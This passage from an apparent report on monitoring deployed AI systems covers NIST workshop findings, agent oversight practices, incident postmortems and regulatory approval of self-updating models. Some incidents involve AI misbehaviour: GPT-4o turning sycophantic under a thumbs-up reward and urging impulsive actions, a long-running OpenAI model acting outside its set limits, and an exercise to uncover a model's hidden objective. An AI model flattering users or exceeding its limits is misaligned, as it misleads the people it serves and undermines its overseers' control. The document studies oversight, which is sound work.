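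They recommend giving monitors such information and choosing alarm limits automatically. Both could reduce the number of alarms, but they could also cause monitors to miss real faults. For example, if the bank adjusts its monitor for an expected rise in young applicants, the monitor may miss a fault in the recorded dates of birth that happens at the same time.

### The NIST workshops

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked a wider group about monitoring in 2025. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, report on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 participants, from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. (These numbers add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements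 by theme and arrived at six categories of monitoring:

- *functionality*: whether the system still works as intended;
- *operations*: whether the service stays consistent across all the computers and networks it runs on;
- *human factors*: how people interact with the system, and whether it is clear and useful to them;
- *security*: where the system is open to attack or misuse;
- *compliance*: whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines;
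- *large-scale impacts*: whether its wider effects are good for people.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the material from the papers, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. Participants wanted to know, for example, how people change their behaviour after using a system for a while, which monitoring the model's accuracy would not show.

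Many of the obstacles also arise in the loan system. Participants said they lacked good collections of correct answers, called *ground truth*. For a language model, it may even be unclear what counts as a correct answer. User feedback is a poor substitute. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, in which case a monitor would mostly record complaints.

Participants also found it hard to detect drift and to tell when a model had become out of date. Some didn't know what level of performance to use as a baseline, or how far performance should fall before someone acts. One asked how a tighter feedback loop between monitoring and corrections affects drift monitoring.

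When the parts of a system run on different computers, each part may keep its own logs, which makes it harder to find the cause of a problem. To reconstruct one loan decision, an engineer might have to match an income forecast on one server with a risk estimate on another and a lending decision on a third. If the logs lack a shared application number or the servers' clocks are out of sync, the engineer may not be able to tell which forecast the lending rule used.

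Suppliers and users also withhold information from each other, for reasons that include trade secrets, legal risk and promises of privacy to customers. A company that rents a model often can't examine its training data or internal workings, and the developer often doesn't know what the company uses the model for. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to the training data, and the team without access failed. Some organisations don't know which systems they should monitor, because employees use AI services through personal accounts.

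Participants also said that thorough monitoring is expensive, that customers may not pay for it, and that qualified people are hard to hire. Organisations have little incentive to report their own incidents.

The list is a good guide to practitioners' worries, but it doesn't rank them. The organisers invited many participants for their existing work on monitoring, and took notes instead of recording the discussions. They also don't report how many people raised each obstacle, so a problem that one person mentioned may get as much space as one that affects nearly everybody.

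### How people monitor AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a payment system. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the interviews and from the 86 survey responses about agents in regular or pilot use.

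Most of these agents depend on people. Human evaluation was the main quality check for 74% of them, and 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on comparing how versions performed with real users.

Limiting the number of steps is a simple way to contain errors. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and one mistake spoils the task. It will complete about 82% of ten-step tasks correctly, but only 13% of hundred-step tasks. A person who checks the work after every ten steps can catch an early mistake before the agent builds 90 more steps on it.

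This arrangement is hard to scale. About a quarter of the agents in the survey served from tens of thousands to more than a million users a day, far too many for experts to read every answer. Participants in the NIST workshops shared this concern and asked how to combine human checks with a second language model acting as a judge. Such a judge is cheap, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

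Updates from suppliers also cause problems. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent whose instructions and tests were built around the old one, even if the new model is more capable. Some teams therefore keep an older model running alongside its replacement. This resembles the switching between stored models described earlier, except that engineers make the decision.

The percentages are approximate. Every question was optional, and even if all 86 respondents had answered, the 74% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Pan and colleagues also recruited many people through their own professional networks and events, and warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The software company LangChain surveyed a larger group of 1,300 professionals in 2024, but it sells tools for building and monitoring agents, and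 people who answer its survey are probably more likely than others to use such tools.

Most monitoring tools for agents collect measurements, logs and *traces*, according to *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of the field. A trace records the steps of a single task. In one of the survey's examples, an agent handles a refund request by checking the company's policy, calling the refund system and then doing a final verification. If the agent skipped the policy check but paid a refund that happened to be allowed, a monitor that checked only final answers would find nothing wrong. A person or program that examined the trace could find the missing step.

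## Incidents in which monitoring or correction failed

After a serious failure, software companies sometimes publish a *postmortem*, a report on what went wrong and how they fixed it. Postmortems contain dates and causes that surveys lack. But companies choose which failures to describe, usually ones customers have already noticed, and they have a reason to present themselves favorably. Faults that software corrected before anyone complained are mostly missing, so these reports can't show whether people correct faults better than software does.

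### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy. But none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, so there was no limit for a monitor to check.

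The problem came from training, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A user who asks whether to leave a steady job for a doubtful business may give a thumbs-up to praise right away, but if they regret the decision a year later, the ratings won't reflect that.

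Before the release, the model did well on standard sets of questions and in an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because one of its measures, thumbs-up ratings, was also one of the new rewards in training. The test therefore partly measured something OpenAI had trained the model to increase. The testers' unease was more independent of the training, though OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well.

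After the release, OpenAI's staff watched early usage and feedback for two days and made all the decisions about how to respond. By Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

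OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It doesn't mention that testers had raised doubts before the release, which OpenAI disclosed in a longer account on 2 May. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) criticised the first account as "relatively thin" and welcomed the second.

### A reward that spread goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explained why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, a much less harmful problem with a similar cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's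 answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increases did not seem alarming, and the company took no action.

The habit became much stronger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the source. One of the personalities ChatGPT offered, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. It mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward it had designed to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words.

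OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to answers given without that personality. The company thinks a feedback loop contributed, because later training stages use some of the model's own answers, and these can repeat a habit that was rewarded earlier. OpenAI found many examples of the habit in the training data for GPT-5.5.

In March 2026, about four months after the first count, OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI's staff noticed this when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's programming tool, and added an instruction there to suppress mentions of goblins.

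### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

A model can also get worse when nobody has retrained it. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three types of processor, and its standard is that answers should be equally good on all of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the surrounding software that broke this standard in August and September 2025.

1. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16%. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had far worse service than others. Anthropic released a repair on 4 September, and it covered the company's own platform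 by 16 September.
2. On 25 August, a faulty setting began to give high probabilities to words or characters that should rarely appear. Some people who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.
3. On 26 August, an attempt to repair one fault exposed another. In December 2024, engineers had discovered that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But it had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. Anthropic restored the earlier code for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

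The third fault resembles the bank's inflated income forecast and raised threshold, where removing one error exposed the other. It was also hard to reproduce, because the same request could work once and fail the next, and the result could depend on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

Users were the first to notice the problem and began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month, when they became more frequent. They rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's series of public notices on the incident, did not list the model Opus 3 as affected until 12 September.

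Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and the results were noisy. A fault in 0.8% of requests also changes an average very little. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 90% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. The average falls by 0.8% × 30 = 0.24 percentage points. By the formula used earlier for the bank, an evaluation would need about 123,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 4.8 points, and about 340 questions are enough. Even a very large evaluation would miss the fault if its questions didn't pass through the faulty routing. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

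Privacy rules that most users would want also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the answers that had gone wrong. A program can detect some errors without anyone reading the conversations, for example by counting Thai characters in replies to English questions. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process after the incident. Subtly worse answers are harder to detect this way, so the engineers still depend on users to report them.

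### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another postmortem with the same pattern of staggered faults and user complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, covers Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Again there were three changes, all in the software and instructions around the models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the models reason, because users had complained that long reasoning made the program appear frozen. Internal tests suggested only a slight loss of quality. Users found the assistant less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April, 34 days later.
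- On 26 March, it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the assistant kept forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. The repair came on 10 April, after 15 days.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of answers. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, after four days.

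The second change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Staff use was a poor check in this case because many employees used a different version of the program (InfoQ, 2026). Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from the engineers trying to reproduce it. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

An outside user found evidence of a change in the program's own records. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 *tool calls*, the steps in which the assistant reads a file, edits one or runs a command. She found that the assistant had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims, and a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the code got worse. But a monitor could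 have tracked daily how many edits came before any research, without needing the correct answers to the programming tasks.

After the repair, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code. The newer one, Opus 4.7, found the bug when it also had the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for automatic review, but Anthropic already knew this code contained a serious bug, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the newer model would raise on ordinary changes.

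### Pausing a model that works for days

In the cases so far, the operators had already released the change to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a deviation that the company found at an earlier stage, while only some of its own staff were using the model. The model can work on a problem for hours or days without help, and it was supposed to stay within the limits that users and the company had set. During monitored use, it sometimes acted outside those limits, a failure that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

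OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. A sequence can need review even when each action in it is allowed. For example, a bank clerk may be allowed to approve any payment up to 10,000, but ten payments of 9,000 to the same account in one afternoon need a second look.

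The new monitor can pause a session automatically and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of the earlier situations. It caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all those it missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access for its staff, and in July it reported no serious violations in the several weeks since.

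The account includes no detection or false-alarm rate, though OpenAI says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. The replays don't repeat the original events exactly, because the model may act differently the second time. OpenAI also presents the episode as support for its policy of releasing models in stages. The argument is reasonable, since pausing a model is far less disruptive when few people depend on it. But the evidence comes from the company whose policy it supports, and OpenAI doesn't report how long the unwanted behaviour went on before someone noticed.

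### Zillow's house purchases

In an older case, the operator couldn't undo a wrong decision. Zillow, an American property website, bought houses, renovated them and resold them. It relied on software that forecast house prices, and it needed resale prices high enough to cover its costs. In October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of work. On 2 November it announced that it would close the programme, Zillow Offers.

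In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million for the next quarter. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that house prices had proved far harder to predict than the company had expected. Later press reports and a shareholder lawsuit put more of the blame on managers, claiming that they had raised the software's offers to buy more houses. The announced results don't separate losses due to bad forecasts from losses due to such decisions, so the case is weak evidence for the common claim that an algorithm alone ruined the business.

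A price forecast can also be right on average and still lose money. Suppose 100 houses are each worth 300,000, and the software values half of them at 285,000 and half at 315,000. If the owners know what their houses are worth, only those with the higher offers will sell, and the company overpays by 15,000 on every house it buys. A monitor that checked the forecasts against all houses sold in the area would find no average error. (These figures are invented and not an estimate of what happened at Zillow.)

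### Which deviations were measurable in advance

OpenAI could have measured sycophancy before the April 2025 update, for example by asking the model the same question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and checking whether it agreed both times. The company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems, but it didn't add such a test to its release process until after the update. Anthropic could have counted foreign characters, or compared each request's length with the type of server that received it. Lawrence wants software to derive checks like the second one from a map of the data flow.

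Nobody would have thought to track the word "goblin" in advance. A program could instead compare the frequency of every word between two versions of a model, but with thousands of words it would raise many false alarms, and some words would change for good reasons. When OpenAI searched for other creature words, someone had to check how the model used each one. Raccoons and pigeons turned out to be part of the habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

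Zillow's problem was that it learned the true resale price of a house only after it had bought, renovated and sold it, and by then it had bought many more. It could have monitored earlier signs, such as the prices of houses that had just gone under contract, but these are also a kind of forecast.

### Would automatic correction have helped?

Automatically undoing recent changes would probably have shortened several of these incidents. If a program had detected the Thai characters on 25 August, it could have restored the earlier setting that day instead of eight days later. Rolling back the traffic change on 29 August would have prevented most of the harm from misrouting, though the original fault would still have affected about 0.8% of requests. A rollback would also have worked for the third fault at Anthropic, because the earlier code contained the workaround. Retraining would not have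 helped in any of the three cases, since nothing was wrong with the models.

Automation would have made things worse if it had relied on the wrong measure. A managing system that promoted whichever version of GPT-4o earned more thumbs-up ratings might well have kept the sycophantic one, and further training on those ratings could have made it more sycophantic. For Claude Code, a program that monitored waiting times would have lowered the reasoning setting, while one that monitored complaints about quality would have raised it, so running both could have switched the setting back and forth. Anthropic had to decide which complaint mattered more, and it eventually let users who want faster answers choose the lower setting.

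Automatic responses can also bring a fault back. On 29 May 2026, a service on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform began to recover from an outage at 12:40 UTC. Two hours later, engineers found that the problem had returned because repeated requests had overloaded the system. Software often resends a failed request, which works well if the fault is brief and affects few users. When thousands of programs do this at once, the extra traffic can overwhelm a system that has only just recovered. The engineers moved the source of these requests to a separate group of servers, and service was back by 17:05.

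Software that lowered Zillow's offers as resale prices weakened would have reacted to old figures and could not have returned the houses already bought. A fixed limit on the number of unsold houses would have been more reliable, because it restricts the company's own actions and needs no forecast. OpenAI's new monitor can also tolerate some prediction errors, because if it pauses a session wrongly, a person loses some time and can let the work continue.

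In every case, people decided on the main correction:

| Incident | Standard | Who or what revealed the deviation | Time to correction | Correction | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Written rule against sycophancy, but no test for it | Testers before release, then early usage and user feedback | 3 days to the first change, about 5 to the full rollback | New instructions, then the earlier version | People |
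| Goblins, 2025–26 | None for word choice | Users and staff | About 4 months from the first count, longer for GPT-5.5 | Withdrew the personality, removed the reward, filtered data | People |
| Claude, 2025 | Same quality on all processors | Mainly users | 8 to 30 days until the first repair of each fault | Rollbacks and repaired routing | People |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Good coding quality, with no published limit | Users | 4 to 34 days | Restored two settings, fixed one bug | People |
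| Long-running model, 2026 | Stay within set limits | Monitored use by staff | Not published | Paused access, further training, new monitor | People, though the new monitor can pause a session |
| Zillow, 2021 | Resale prices that cover costs | Lower expected resale prices | About 2 weeks from the purchasing pause to the announced closure | Closed the programme | People |

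## Approving changes that a system makes to itself

When a regulator approves a medical model, it has examined one version of the model. If the model then retrains itself every month, doctors will soon be using a version that no regulator has examined. The regulator could require a new review for every change, but then the software would have to wait for a decision before each correction. The regulator could instead approve a procedure for making changes and allow any change that follows it. The safety of later versions then depends on how well the procedure separates good changes from bad ones.

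### How small losses add up

A simple procedure is to approve an update if tests show that it is not much worse than the version in use. The procedure allows a small drop in accuracy because no test can prove that two models have exactly the same accuracy, and because an update may have other advantages, such as needing fewer measurements from patients.

Suppose an update is approved if its accuracy is no more than one percentage point below the current model's. If the current model is right in 90% of cases, an update with 89% accuracy passes. The next update is compared with that one, so 88% passes too. After ten such updates, accuracy is down to 80%, although every update met the rule. Researchers who study drug trials call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. It can happen there when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last.

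Larger tests don't stop small losses from adding up. Suppose each update is half a point less accurate than the one before, and on 5% of cases one version is right and the other is wrong. With about 12,400 labelled cases, a standard test at the 5% level would approve such an update 80% of the time. With more cases it would approve the update almost every time, because the loss is within the tolerance. Twenty such updates, released weekly, would lower accuracy from 90% to 80% within five months.

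### Six approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how different policies handle this. Their models diagnose a condition, and the tests use two measures: *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the condition whom the model detects, and *specificity*, the share of patients without it whom the model correctly clears. An update is acceptable if it loses no more than five points on either measure and improves at least one. They compared six policies:

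- *Fixed* keeps the original model.
- *Blind* approves every update.
- *Reset* compares each update with the latest approved version.
- *Baseline* compares each update with the original.
- *BAC*, short for "bad approval count", compares each update with every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds.
- *BABR*, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons but allows more room for error after a company has delivered a proven improvement.

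In one scenario, each proposed model lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures taking turns. Each update looks like a reasonable trade, but every pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points. In another, the proposals improved at first and then alternately got worse and better. In a third, the company retrained the same type of model on a growing set of data, so its proposals generally improved. The table gives the sensitivity of the approved models:

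| Policy | Steady decline, at the end | Ups and downs, at the end | Growing data, average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Reset lost about seven points in the first scenario, because it compared each model only with its predecessor. Baseline prevented that loss but did badly in the second scenario, where the original model was poor and almost any later version could beat it. BAC and BABR did well in both. With the one-point tolerance, if a model had improved from 90% to 94%, Baseline would let it fall to 89%, while BAC would let it fall only to 93%, apart from occasional testing errors.

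In the third scenario, the main drawback of this protection was that it delayed improvements. Blind approved 39 models, while BAC and BABR approved between three and four on average, including the original. Many of the updates they rejected were useful but too small for the tests to confirm. The company eventually proposed a version that was clearly better, so every policy except Fixed finished with a sensitivity of about 95%. Over the whole period, however, the average sensitivity under BAC was almost ten percentage points lower than under Blind.

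The limit on errors causes part of the delay. If BAC divided its error allowance evenly, each round's tests could have only a little over a 1% chance of a bad approval, instead of the 5% that Reset allows for each test. A test would then need about 50% more cases to have the same chance of approving a good update.

When Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were four points better each time, the loss of sensitivity under BAC was smaller. Sensitivity averaged 75.3% under BAC and 79.0% under Blind, and both ended at about 80%. They report a final gap of 4% between BABR and Reset in the text, but their table shows no such gap.

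BAC failed in a simulation where the ranking of the models changed over time. Proposed models were worse than the approved model on average but better at certain moments, and BAC sometimes approved them then. As a result, its average sensitivity was about 2.5 points lower than if it had kept the original model. This is a serious weakness, since drift is a main reason for wanting automatic updates. For example, a model fitted to a recession may beat the old one for a year and then do worse once the recession ends.

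### A policy that can decline to predict

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method, L2A, for approving updates when the population changes. L2A keeps a range of approval strategies, from ones that approve new models readily to ones that require a lot of evidence, and gives more weight to those that have done well on recent cases. It can also decline to make a prediction, which would usually mean leaving the case to a doctor.

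Declining a case counts as a fixed loss, δ, on the same scale as the model's errors. Feng proves that if the population changes by no more than a known amount between rounds, the average loss stays below δ + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. For example, if a wrong diagnosis counts as 1, a case left to a doctor counts as 0.15, and the margin is 0.02, the average loss stays below 0.17 per case, however bad the company's updates are. In simulations and tests on real data, L2A declined more often when performance frequently dropped, and approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

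The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the penalty the hospital sets for declining a case. If the penalty is too high, the limit permits a poor model, and if it is too low, doctors get most of the cases back. The limit applies to an average over the whole period, so one month can be much worse. The method also needs correct labels for a random sample of patients in every round, so it doesn't suit a bank that waits a year to learn whether borrowers repay. Feng excludes models that predict the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without it.

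### Change control plans in the United States

The FDA used to approve only "locked" models, which stay the same after approval, and a company needed a new review for any significant change. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025, but the details here come from the 2024 text.

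A plan has three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes and the performance that the device should have after each one.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the criteria that an update must meet.
3. The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

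Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting data from new equipment, and improving the model for a group of patients with little earlier data. The device must keep its intended use. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a program examines photographs of skin lesions, and its plan allows new phones and tablets if their cameras meet a minimum standard. The manufacturer can add two smartphones without a new review, but it needs a review to add a heat-sensing camera or to sell a version directly to patients.

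Even a change listed in the plan needs a new review if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol. For example, a company might retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but have to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol. It must then submit the device again. A device changed in breach of its plan generally becomes illegal to sell, and the agency can seize it.

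The guidance also covers updates that software makes without human input. The FDA regards these as more complex and says only that it "will consider" plans for them. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far the software can change and encourages them to discuss automatic updates with the agency before applying. A plan should also state how often updates will happen and whether all devices will get the same one. If each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, there may soon be hundreds of different versions, and testing one would provide little evidence of how the others perform.

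The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the latest version to guard against gradual decline. This combines Baseline and Reset. With a one-point tolerance, it would prevent the fall from 90% to 80%, because no version could go below 89%. But if updates had first raised accuracy to 94%, five losses of one point each could bring it down to 89% without breaking either rule. BAC would prevent this. The guidance doesn't set a general tolerance, so how well this protects against decline depends on the criteria in each plan.

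Another rule limits decline from one company's product to the next. Many devices in the United States get approval because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the new one has to match the version from before any changes were made under that plan. A changed version can be used for comparison only after the agency has cleared it in a later submission.

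### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's credit. Before a provider puts such a system on the market, the system must go through a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

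For example, the bank could state that it will retrain its loan-default predictor every quarter on the latest two years of loans, with the same inputs, and release the new version only if it passes certain tests. Those retrainings would not need a new assessment. Adding customers' shopping records as an input would fall outside the description, and the bank would have to consider whether it was a substantial modification.

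Article 43(4) sets no tolerance and doesn't require a comparison with earlier versions, so by itself it would not prevent bio-creep. Providers of credit systems also normally carry out the assessment themselves. An American manufacturer must convince the FDA that its plan is sound before using it. A European bank that builds its own system can judge its own plan, though the authorities can inspect the documents later. The Act's other requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, still apply after each change.

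Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The bank's missing repayment records for refused applicants can create such a feedback loop. The Act doesn't prescribe a remedy, such as the random loans described earlier.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems, which matters for Lawrence's chains of components. Gauci (2026) points out in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* that the NIST report found no validated methods for this kind of monitoring. The European Commission must publish guidance on it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026).

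Most of these duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the stand-alone systems, so the bank has until December 2027. It is less clear when monitoring duties start for products. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, says monitoring and incident reporting became compulsory for some AI systems in regulated products on 2 August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the 2028 date for the rest of their obligations.

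### Slow decline or slow repair

One argument for strict limits is that companies can change software easily. A company that can propose an update every week has many chances to get a bad one past a test by luck. Its interests may also differ from those of patients. Feng and colleagues note that drug companies have made changes of little medical value to extend patents, keep prices high or make it difficult for competitors to compare products. Limits fixed in advance also stop a company from relaxing its criteria after seeing a disappointing result.

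The case for faster approval is that keeping the old model can also be harmful. Feng points out that locked models can get worse as medical practice and patients change. A plan also covers only the changes someone foresaw, and the FDA advises manufacturers to keep the list of planned changes short and specific. If a laboratory switches to a new kind of blood test, as happened at Clalit, a plan that only allows retraining on more of the old data may not cover the repair.

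Which danger is greater depends on the size of the errors and how long they last. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a month and drift has raised its error rate from 10% to 15%. It then makes 500 extra errors a month, so a two-month wait for approval costs 1,000 errors. An update that makes the model one point worse costs only 100 errors a month and takes ten months to do as much damage. But if the procedure lets through ten such updates, the model makes 1,000 extra errors every month until someone notices. (These figures are invented.)

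A regulator can reduce this conflict by treating temporary measures differently from new models. Returning to an approved version or leaving cases to a doctor doesn't require proof that a newly trained model works, so a plan can allow either at short notice while the new model goes through stricter tests. The FDA's suggested questions for manufacturers include whether they have criteria for restoring an earlier version. Both measures have the limits described earlier, so a hospital would still need a reasonably fast way to get the permanent repair approved.

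Feng and colleagues doubt that any fully automatic policy can approve good updates quickly and also limit errors indefinitely. They suggest that experts review the system thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between. The reviewers could compare the current model with the best earlier version on fresh cases to catch a decline that no individual test had revealed.
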